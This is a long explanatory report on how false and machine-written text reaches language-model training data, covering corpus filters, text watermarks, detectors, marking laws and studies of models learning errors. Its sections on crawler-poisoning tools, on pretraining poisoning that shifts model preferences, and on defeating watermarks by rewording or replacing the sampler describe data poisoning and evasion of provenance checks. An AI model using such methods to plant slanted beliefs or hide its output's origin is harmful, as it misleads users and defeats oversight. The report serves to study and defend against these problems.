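A search engine can also delist a page, which means leaving it out of search results while it stays online. The page's owner doesn't have to cooperate, and delisting could stop a chatbot from finding the page. But it works only for chatbots that use that search engine, and it doesn't affect other pages that have already repeated the claim. No published study seems to have tested whether delisting a false page changes what chatbots answer.

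For something as obscure as bixonimania, publishing an accurate page may work better than removing the false ones. If every false page disappeared, a chatbot would find nothing and might still answer as if the disease were real. After *Nature* reported the hoax and Wikipedia had an article about it, a search for the word could find pages that identify the disease as fake. Several chatbots improved after *Nature*'s report, but the preprint server withdrew the preprints three days later, so nobody can tell which helped more. An accurate page helps only chatbots that search the web, since new models may still learn the hoax from older crawls.

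## How crawled pages become training data, and what the filters miss

A false page can influence a later model only if it gets into a pretraining corpus and passes the developer's filters. The largest AI companies do not publish their corpora, so most of the evidence comes from open ones, which anyone can download and search.

### Which parts of the record developers collect

Many open corpora consist largely of text from Common Crawl, but the archive holds only a sample of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the project's main crawl engineer, who calls its share of all web addresses "very, very small". *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a test in which 41% of the useful factual pages returned by a search were missing from the developer's raw corpus. The filters had discarded another 24% from it, and only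 35% reached the final corpus.

Developers also take large parts of the record directly from archives and publishers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus, collected from 30 sources in late 2024, that contains only public-domain and openly licensed text.

| Part of the record | What the Common Pile takes |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Official database copies of English-language Wikimedia sites |
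| arXiv | Openly licensed papers, and the abstracts of all papers |
| PubMed Central | Openly licensed articles |
| Other scholarship | Openly licensed papers from peS2o, a collection of text from open-access PDFs |
| Court opinions | 40 million pages from the Caselaw Access Project and 900,000 cases from CourtListener |
| Web pages | Openly licensed pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots |

The court collections contain judges' opinions, not the parties' briefs, so an invented case enters training data through them only if a judge mentions it. These collections hold documents like Castel's ruling in *Mata*, which has the fake *Varghese* opinion attached.

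### Corrections that stay behind

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched the training corpus peS2o for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The corpus contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. For health and biology papers, the share was nearly half. In a sample of 145 papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. An AI model did almost all the reading for this study, and Gracia cofounded the company that makes the measurement tool. But a check of 150 matches confirmed 145, so the count is probably close.

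Gracia also found that peS2o drops almost all reference lists; only three of 3,001 papers had one. When a paper's list is dropped, a phantom reference loses its title, journal and page numbers, but the sentence that relied on it stays. This corpus therefore mostly receives an unsupported claim, perhaps with a surname and a year beside it. Other corpora may keep the lists.

Training data can also lack legal corrections. EurlexResources, a training dataset of European Union laws, contains the laws as first published. Of the 2,082 officially corrected errors that Gracia could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were still in the dataset.

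Warnings about invented cases are no more likely to reach a corpus. Westlaw and Lexis add theirs to their own commercial copies of opinions. The steps *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists for cleaning CourtListener's free copies deal with scanning errors, boilerplate and faulty tags. A judge's own warning stays in the opinion, but a model may not process it together with the fake case. Kandpal and colleagues trained their models on pieces of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 3,000 words. In a ruling as long as Castel's, the *Varghese* appendix would probably be in a different piece from the finding that ChatGPT had invented the case.

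### What each filter measures

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents the best-known open pipeline, which turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Newer pipelines differ in detail, but *AICC* (2025) still uses much the same sequence of steps, and *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of such pipelines "largely homogeneous". Suppose a clear, well-written English article about insomnia, with ten real references and one fabricated one, goes through these steps.

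First, a program extracts the main text from the page's code and discards menus and other boilerplate. This keeps the article but may remove some of the evidence that it is unreliable. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) deletes all web addresses at this stage, including any dead link in the phantom reference. An extractor might also mistake a retraction banner for boilerplate, though no study seems to have tested this.

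Next, a classifier estimates from letter patterns whether the text is English. FineWeb requires a score of at least 0.65, and about 40% of crawled documents reach it, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). The phantom's title doesn't lower the score because it is written in ordinary English.

Simple rules then remove pages that are too short or repetitive, contain placeholder text or have too few common words. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied a similar set of rules, including the language test, to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 13% of the text was left. But the insomnia article is ordinary prose and would pass.

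Many pipelines add a learned quality classifier. The one behind FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, rates how educational a page is. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), another open pipeline, learned to recognize good text from two kinds of examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists these as text in an instruction format and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. This classifier and the removal of duplicates left about 2% of the text in Mohri and colleagues' sample. A clear explanation of insomnia resembles the text that both classifiers rate highly, whether or not its sources exist.

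Finally, the pipeline looks for near-duplicates, usually with a method called MinHash. FineWeb's version computes 112 short codes from each document's five-word sequences and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight codes match in any group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that the two have in common, the chance of catching them is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

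The chance that deduplication matches two pages is about 77% when their similarity is 0.75, but only 5% when it is 0.5. Two different articles that cite the same nonexistent source share almost no text sequences, so both stay in the dataset.

Corrected and uncorrected copies of the same paper are nearly identical, so FineWeb treats them as duplicates and keeps one at random. If a snapshot contains three uncorrected copies and one corrected copy, the corrected one has a one in four chance of being kept. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from each snapshot separately, because doing it across all 96 had brought little benefit. An old, uncorrected copy can therefore stay in the corpus even if a later snapshot has the correction.

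Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared four well-known pipelines in *CORTEX*. They judged that DataComp-LM and the older C4 ignore factual accuracy, and that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only partly. They have an interest in the comparison because their own pipeline scores accuracy directly, but their judgment is consistent with what the published filters measure.

### Deliberately false text and code

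Some opponents of AI run tools that feed false or meaningless pages to crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used these tools' output to test whether filters notice errors. One service, Poison Fountain, generates technical text and computer code with deliberate mistakes. Three of the researchers examined 322 samples and found defects in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. The defects included false facts, broken logic and calls to nonexistent functions, the programming equivalent of phantom references.

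The team ran the code through the public pipeline for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, nearly the same share as before filtering.

The results for text varied much more between pipelines.

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
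|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Technical documentation is a better comparison than the unfiltered pages, because most Poison Fountain text imitates documentation and only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. FineWeb removed most of the false text and almost all of the real documentation. C4 kept about half of each, and DataComp-LM rejected nearly everything. None of the three filters separated true text from false. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the false text a slightly higher average score than it gave ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14).

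Zhang and colleagues also traced real pages from another tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl copied 53 of these pages in 2025. Two of that year's snapshots held 36 of them, and the team found one in the parts of FineWeb that came from those two snapshots. FineWeb's language filter had given the page's garbled sentences a score of 0.985 for English. One page among more than 443 million documents is negligible in itself, but one in 36 is close to the 3% survival rate the team measured when it ran archived maze pages through its copy of the pipeline. This agreement makes the other measured rates more believable.

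The code result depends on somebody uploading the defective files to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their data. All four pipelines are public, and a company's private filters may do better.

### Filters that would test for truth

The simplest approach is to trust some sites more than others. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a separate crawl that started from hand-made lists of valuable sites and kept the 2.83% of the text that scored highest for quality. Compared with ordinary web data, this text improved results by about two points in each of three groups of benchmarks. The test does not separate the effect of the sites from that of the quality score. The main drawback is the work of choosing the sites. Such a list could exclude a hoax on an unknown blog, but it would let in the phantom references in *PNAS* and NeurIPS papers.

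Removing retracted papers would take very little computing time. *Africa-Papers* (2026) describes a program that compares DOIs and titles with lists of known papers about two million times a second. It was built to find duplicates, but a similar program could use the free Retraction Watch Database, and a billion lookups would take about eight minutes. But the filter would miss nearly all of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, because journals had put notices on so few of them. It would also remove some accurate text, since notices cited plagiarism for 11% of the retracted papers that Gracia matched and duplicate publication for 10%.

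Gracia therefore suggests attaching the notice to the document, so that each developer can drop the document, replace it or train on it with a warning. In a related test, Gracia showed five models an original and a corrected passage of law and asked which applied. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time. When each passage had a date and a label, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time. The labels were in the question, though, and nobody has yet shown that labels work as well in training data.

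Looking up every reference is feasible for scholarly papers, since Zhao's and Topaz's teams each checked about 100 million. No one seems to have published the cost of checking a whole corpus or trained a model on a corpus checked this way. False alarms would do less harm here than at a journal, where they can delay a sound paper. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references and the developer deletes only the flagged lines, the corpus loses 1% of its real references and nobody is accused. Deleting every flagged paper would be far more wasteful, because many sound papers would get at least one false flag. But deleting only the reference leaves the claim it was cited to support. Many web pages also cite sources too loosely for a program to look them up.

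A language model could instead judge whether each document is accurate. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of excerpts for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. A smaller model then learned to give each text a score s for each quality, such that the probability of the judge preferring text j to text i is

1/(1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Scoring 322 million documents took the equivalent of about 2,300 hours on one graphics processor. The team kept documents that scored above the median on all three qualities and trained a small model on them. It averaged 39.0% on benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The accuracy score may have contributed little, since another version reached 39.6% after the team accidentally set a lower threshold for accuracy and a higher one for structure. Each figure comes from a single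 training run.

The scorer also doesn't check claims or references against outside sources. It is trained to recognize text that another model rated as accurate, and a neatly formatted phantom reference could make a claim look better supported. Asking a model about papers from memory is no better, since the models Thelwall tested missed most retractions.

The compute required rises quickly with corpus size. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion documents for "technical correctness" and eleven other properties, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours. The AliceAI developers calculated that running their large classifier on everything would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. They first applied filters that need less compute, which reduced the total more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. Their classifier identifies pages with useful facts but does not check those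 facts against evidence. Checking them would take far more compute, and Gan and colleagues already consider it "prohibitively expensive" to have leading models merely score trillions of tokens.

Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering is worth doing. In their experiments, large models that trained long enough predicted text better after learning from unfiltered Common Crawl than from filtered versions. They estimate that reaching this point with the whole archive would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They also had a model classify Common Crawl pages that matched questions in four subjects, such as astronomy and medical genetics. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This result is reassuring for well-known facts, but less so for references to works that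 don't exist, because few pages contradict them.

### Training only on old text

A developer could avoid almost all machine-written falsehoods by using only text from before 2022. Crawl dates make this easy to enforce, since a page that Common Crawl copied in 2021 cannot contain anything written later. Publication dates are less useful because a site's owner can rewrite an old page and, according to Gan and colleagues, most pipelines do not keep the dates.

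The Common Crawl collection that Mohri and colleagues used ends in 2022 and has 240 trillion tokens, but strict filtering leaves only about 3.8 trillion. The developers of Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model from 2025, trained it on 36 trillion. To reach that amount with text from 2022 or earlier, a developer would have to loosen the filters, repeat the same text many times or add machine-written text.

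Text drawn from old sources may also be machine-written. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small mathematics model, notes that most of the non-synthetic web documents in the corpus predate 2025. But about 40% of the corpus's filtered web text is machine-written rewrites of pages from the same crawl. These rewrites may repeat false statements from the original pages.

A cut-off at 2022 would exclude all later research, law and news, and later warnings about older falsehoods. A 2020 paper retracted in 2023 would stay in the corpus with no sign of the retraction. Phantom references that people made up would stay too, including Elsevier's sample article by Van der Geer. A developer could keep newer text and screen it with AI-text detectors, but these only estimate whether AI wrote a page and don't check its accuracy.

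### What developers disclose

In 2024 Penedo and colleagues described training data curation as a set of "closely guarded trade secrets". A year later, *Essential-Web v1.0* observed that even developers who release their models for download rarely say what is in the training data, and that openness was declining. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft* says that the public does not know whether Google, Meta and Microsoft use Common Crawl, let alone how they filter it. Zhang and colleagues chose Common Crawl for their study partly because AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers fetch or store.

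Some developers outside the leading group now give more detail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's web data began as 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, and gives the amount of text left after each main step. It also says that the developers ran a quality classifier on English web pages, science and code, but not on mathematics. The AliceAI report says that one of its smaller classifiers had rejected valuable pages. These details show what the developers tried to measure, but an outsider would need the pages and the classifiers to check the results.

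Gracia could count the retracted papers in peS2o, and Zhang and colleagues could find a single maze page in FineWeb, because both corpora are public. If a company with a private corpus said its filters remove phantom references, nobody outside the company could check this with a similar search.

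## Marking and detecting machine-written text

The usual filters don't test whether a page is true. A developer could instead try to remove everything a model wrote, but would have to know where each text came from. An AI company can hide a statistical watermark in its model's choice of words, or attach a signed record to a file. When a text has neither, the developer has to use a detector to guess from the style.

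### How a watermark hides in word choices

A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability, and an ordinary program then picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. A watermark replaces the random numbers used for this pick with numbers that depend on a secret key.

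SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, picks words through a tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes step by step:

1. A program combines the key with the last few words to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score for each round, called a g-value. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. The program draws a set of candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear many times, and pairs them at random.
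4. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value for that round advances, and chance settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

A tournament with 30 rounds would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion. Software can avoid drawing them by directly calculating each word's chance of winning.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and there is only one round. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%. The key's values change with the preceding words and favor each word equally often, so neither becomes more common overall. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers.

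The average g-value of the chosen word does change. After one round it is

0.5 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible words. For two equally likely words this gives 0.625. But when only one word is right, as in "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", its probability is close to 1, the average stays at 0.5 and the word carries almost no evidence. Factual passages and computer code therefore have weaker watermarks than loose prose.

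### Testing a passage for the watermark

Anyone with the key can recompute the g-values of the words in a passage, without running the language model. In unmarked text about half of them should be 1. *TextSeal* (2026) measures the excess with the statistic

z = (S − Nμ₀)/(σ₀√N)

S is the sum of the g-values and N is their number. In unmarked text, a single g-value has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, both 0.5 if the g-value is a fair coin flip.

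A 200-token passage with 30 rounds has 6,000 g-values. Without a watermark, their sum should be about 3,000, with a standard deviation of 39. Suppose the sum is 3,120, so 52% of the values are 1. Then z is 3.1, and only about one unmarked passage in 1,000 would score that high. A 400-token passage with the same 52% would have a z of 4.4, which about one unmarked passage in 170,000 would reach. The calculation assumes the g-values are independent, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

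Later rounds add less evidence because the surviving candidates are less varied. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a version of the test that gives early rounds more weight. SynthID also has a trained detector, but *TextSeal* avoids it, noting that in legal or regulatory use a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Editing weakens the watermark quickly because each seed depends on the preceding words. If someone replaces a word, the detector also computes the wrong seeds for the next few words. Suppose each seed uses four preceding words and an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word still provides evidence of the watermark only if it and the four words before it are unchanged, which is true of 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of words. In the 200-token example, z would fall from 3.1 to about 0.7, well within the normal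 range for unmarked text.

OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar loss. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. On psychology texts, the detector then found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, and fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

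textGrain's weaker signal is partly deliberate. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the method limits how much of the randomness the watermark uses up, which reduces repetitive text but makes detection harder. The Decoder reported that an earlier, then-unreleased OpenAI watermark was supposedly 99.9% effective given enough text. That figure means little without a passage length, and it was unclear how well the watermark would survive heavy editing or translation.

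### Signed records attached to files

Under C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, software that creates or edits a file writes a short record of what it did and adds a digital fingerprint of the content. The company behind the software signs the record with a private key. Others can check the signature with the company's public key, and if someone has altered the content, the fingerprint no longer matches. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the standard.

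A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high z-score, because an unmarked file cannot have one by coincidence. It is also easier to check. Anthropic offers a free public tool that checks the records Claude attaches to images and other supported files. The records show only that Claude made or processed the file, and do not identify the user.

But the record is easy to lose because it is stored in the file's metadata, separate from the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) called the same kind of metadata on ChatGPT's images "trivial to remove".

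Text loses its record even more easily. When a lawyer copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a brief, the record isn't copied, though a watermark would be, because it is in the words themselves. Even if a web page had a signed record, a curation pipeline would normally discard it when extracting the main text. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Guessing from style

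AI-text detectors work without a key or a record. Some, such as Pangram, are trained on labeled examples of human and machine-written text. Others, such as Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable a text is. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, but so is some human writing on routine subjects. Binoculars therefore measures how unpredictable a passage's words are to one model, then divides that by how unpredictable a second model's predictions for the passage are to the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

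Visokay and colleagues tested detectors from both families before estimating how much of the web is machine-written. The table shows how much AI text two freely available detectors caught.

| Kind of text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated, English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| AI-generated, other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| Written jointly by people and AI, English | 94.2% | 34.1% |

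The first and last rows come from different tests. The jointly written texts involved current models, while much of the fully AI-generated text came from models from around 2023, so the table doesn't show that joint writing is easier for Pangram to detect.

The team set the open Pangram model to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, almost none of which a language model could have written, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. For both groups combined, the rate ranged from 9.0% on moderately central sites to 12.9% on the most central ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them. Open Pangram wrongly flagged fewer pages than Binoculars on .edu and .gov sites, but more on .com sites.

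The newer commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 70.8% of the AI-generated texts in other languages. But the company charges by the word, so the team used it only to check the other detectors.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

Known error rates make it possible to estimate how many pages are really machine-written. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI text that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human text that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share combines correct flags and false ones:

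flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the open Pangram model flags 250 of 1,000 English-only pages. With a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.955, the true share of AI pages is (0.25 + 0.955 − 1)/(0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.205/0.675, or about 30%. Of the roughly 304 AI pages, the detector caught 219 and missed 85. It also wrongly flagged 31 of the 696 human pages.

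The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. On mixed-language pages, where specificity is 0.715, the same 250 flags would give a negative share, because 1,000 human-written pages should produce about 285 flags. Sensitivity can also be overestimated. The open Pangram model scored very well on one benchmark because it had trained on similar examples. When Visokay's team excluded that benchmark, the model's estimated sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text fell from 0.899 to 0.725. Using the higher figure would lower the estimate in the example from 30% to 24%.

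Visokay's team therefore used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which specificity varies with language, page length and type of site, and the final estimate includes the uncertainty in the error rates. The results for non-English pages are still less reliable, because more than half of those pages were in languages that none of the team's test sets covered.

The formula works for large groups of pages but can't show who wrote a particular page. In the example, a human wrote about one in eight of the flagged pages. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its newly chosen winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they described the case.

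### Knowing the origin doesn't settle the truth

A phantom reference that a person retypes from a chatbot's answer has no signed record, and the typed words around it will normally hide any watermark. Even an exact copy is usually too short to test for a watermark. A 40-token reference with the same 52% of g-values equal to 1 would have a z of about 1.4, and one in twelve unwatermarked references would score that high by chance. The signal could be even weaker because an author's name often leaves little choice about the initials that follow. People invented some phantom references themselves, and detecting machine-written text would not catch those.

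Accurate text can carry a strong watermark. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude has one because Claude chooses every word. A filter that rejected watermarked text would therefore discard a sound Portuguese clinical study that Claude had translated into English, along with accurate explanations that a model wrote from scratch. The watermark also does not show whether someone later changed the text, since a false reference can be added to a long watermarked article without removing the signal from the rest.

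Knowing that a model wrote a text can still be a reason to check it. If a reviewer learned that a model had written most of a manuscript, looking up every reference would be a sensible next step. The reviewer would need reference-checking tools for this, because a watermark cannot show whether a reference is real.

### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, this duty began on August 2, 2026. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as technically feasible.

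Systems launched before that date got a transition period. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a very short news item, reports that companies had to mark AI output from December 2, 2026. This is probably when the transition period ended, since the Commission says the duty itself began in August. If so, older systems must now comply too.

Organizations that publish AI text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Journals presumably qualify for this exception even when their reviewers miss a fabricated reference. The AI company has a separate duty to mark the text in a machine-readable form.

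The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. According to Information Age, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the rules, which exempt very short text. Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the code, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*), and a single phantom reference is much shorter than that.

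China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require visible labels for readers and hidden ones in a file's metadata. CEPA, an American think tank, considers them stricter than Western rules. A visible label can warn a reader who has no detector, but someone who copies the text can leave the label out. The hidden label is as easy to lose as a C2PA record. The United States has no federal marking requirement, and California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

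### Who marks text, and who can check it

In 2024, Google became the first company to watermark text on a large scale, on Gemini's website and in its app. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of the watermark in text from one Gemini model's programming interface (API), which businesses use to build their own products. This matched what Google had said.

Anthropic now marks text worldwide, because it has no dependable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its supported models range from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would add its watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, API customers can turn it on for selected models, but it is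 off by default.

Outsiders can check few of these claims. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, and cites the risk of errors as a reason. Anthropic's is open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates. There seem to be no published audits of how many companies comply with Article 50.

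Gaps would remain even if all the large companies complied. Each detector recognizes only its own company's watermark, so someone checking a page of unknown origin might need several detectors. A person who runs a downloadable model can avoid the watermark by replacing the watermarking program with an ordinary random number generator. Anyone can have a second, unmarked model rewrite the text. Watermarks therefore work best on text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, which probably includes many authors who copy a chatbot's references without checking them.

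### Using marks to filter training data

A company's easiest use of watermarks would be to keep its own output out of its next model's training data, because it has the key and the basic test needs no language model. But Anthropic doesn't mention this use in its explanations of its watermark, and no large developer seems to have announced that it filters training data this way. *TextSeal* proposes a watermark partly to protect a company against rivals who train their models on its output.

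Such a filter would also come late, because about 24% of web pages already contained AI text in August 2026, two months before OpenAI announced its watermark. On new pages, it would remove some human writing too. At the 1% false-positive rate in OpenAI's tests, it would delete about 10 million of every billion unmarked pages. A developer could delete fewer by setting a stricter threshold, but the filter would then miss more marked pages, especially short or edited ones.

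Some developers add machine-rewritten pages to their corpora on purpose, so they may not want to exclude machine-written text. They could still use a watermark to limit how much of it they include or to pick out pages for closer checking, but the watermark would not show which statements are false.

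## What models learn from false and machine-written text

Filters and watermarks do not keep all false text out of training data, so later models will train on some of it. A model could learn a particular falsehood, such as a nonexistent source that several papers cite. In bulk, machine-written text could also make each generation of models less varied and less accurate than the last, even if no single page matters much. Researchers have mostly studied these two dangers separately.

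### A nonsense phrase that models repeat

The best-known error that language models seem to have learned from scientific papers is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which doesn't refer to any real technique. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitized them misread the column breaks and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, offered a similar explanation as speculation in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

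The phrase next appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Both papers predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot made the original mistake.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one, and MDPI had corrected the phrase in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the wording in one of its papers as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then issued a correction.

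Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from one version of GPT-3.5 all contained it, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

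That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. GPT-3 is also about 100 times the size of GPT-2, so it may have memorized rare text that GPT-2 was trained on but didn't memorize. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether the phrase is in it or how often it appears. The prompts also came from the articles that the software had misread, so a model that had memorized a faulty scan could complete the sentence without having learned "vegetative electron microscopy" as the name of a technique.

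The test also doesn't show that chatbots spread the phrase. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, where the translation error could easily recur. The retracted paper came out in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until late November of that year. Magazinov suspects that an AI model was involved, but authors could also have copied the phrase from each other.

### How many copies a model needs

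Researchers have to control the training text to measure how many times a fact must appear before a model learns it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed short biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text, for a total of about a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. A small model trained from scratch on this mixture rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100.

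Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to test less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing. With it, the model needed about 50% more appearances of a fact to learn it, although its average prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 2%. A developer who tracks only average error would miss the loss of rare facts.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a commercial chatbot. The model had about 40 million parameters (adjustable settings), and much larger models can usually learn from fewer examples. But a real corpus has trillions of tokens, so the copies of a rare fact are much further apart and the model has more time to forget it between them.

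*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* tests references directly, using Google Scholar citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training data. GPT-4.1 listed from memory five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with citation count. The fitted curve reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, and references became nearly perfect at around 1,250.

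Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, while coauthors and journals were rarely right below about 1,000 citations. The year's accuracy did not depend on citations, apparently because the model filled in a plausible year for the subject. The sample is small, and GPT-4.1 chose which papers to list, so papers it had never learned were unlikely to appear. Still, if models learn phantom references as they learn real ones, a phantom reference would have to appear in the training data dozens of times before a model could reliably reproduce even its title.

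### Training models on false claims

Researchers have also trained models on false or slanted statements. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these passages made up 0.001% of the training text, the models' preference for the favored company rose by 3–11 percentage points. Instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to answer requests, reduced the effect to 1.5–4 points.

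The smallest share Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001%. For the largest model, which trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, that amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 short passages. A phantom reference is much rarer. If 50 papers cite it and each citation takes 40 tokens, it contributes 2,000 tokens. In a corpus the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens), its share would be 75,000 times smaller than 0.001%.

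How often a model repeats a falsehood also depends on the share of true statements on the same point in its training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training existing models only on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. (The abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% upward, which the paper's own results contradict.) Many texts give the correct date for the end of World War I, and these can offset a false one. A phantom reference has no correct version, so only real references on the same subject can offset it.

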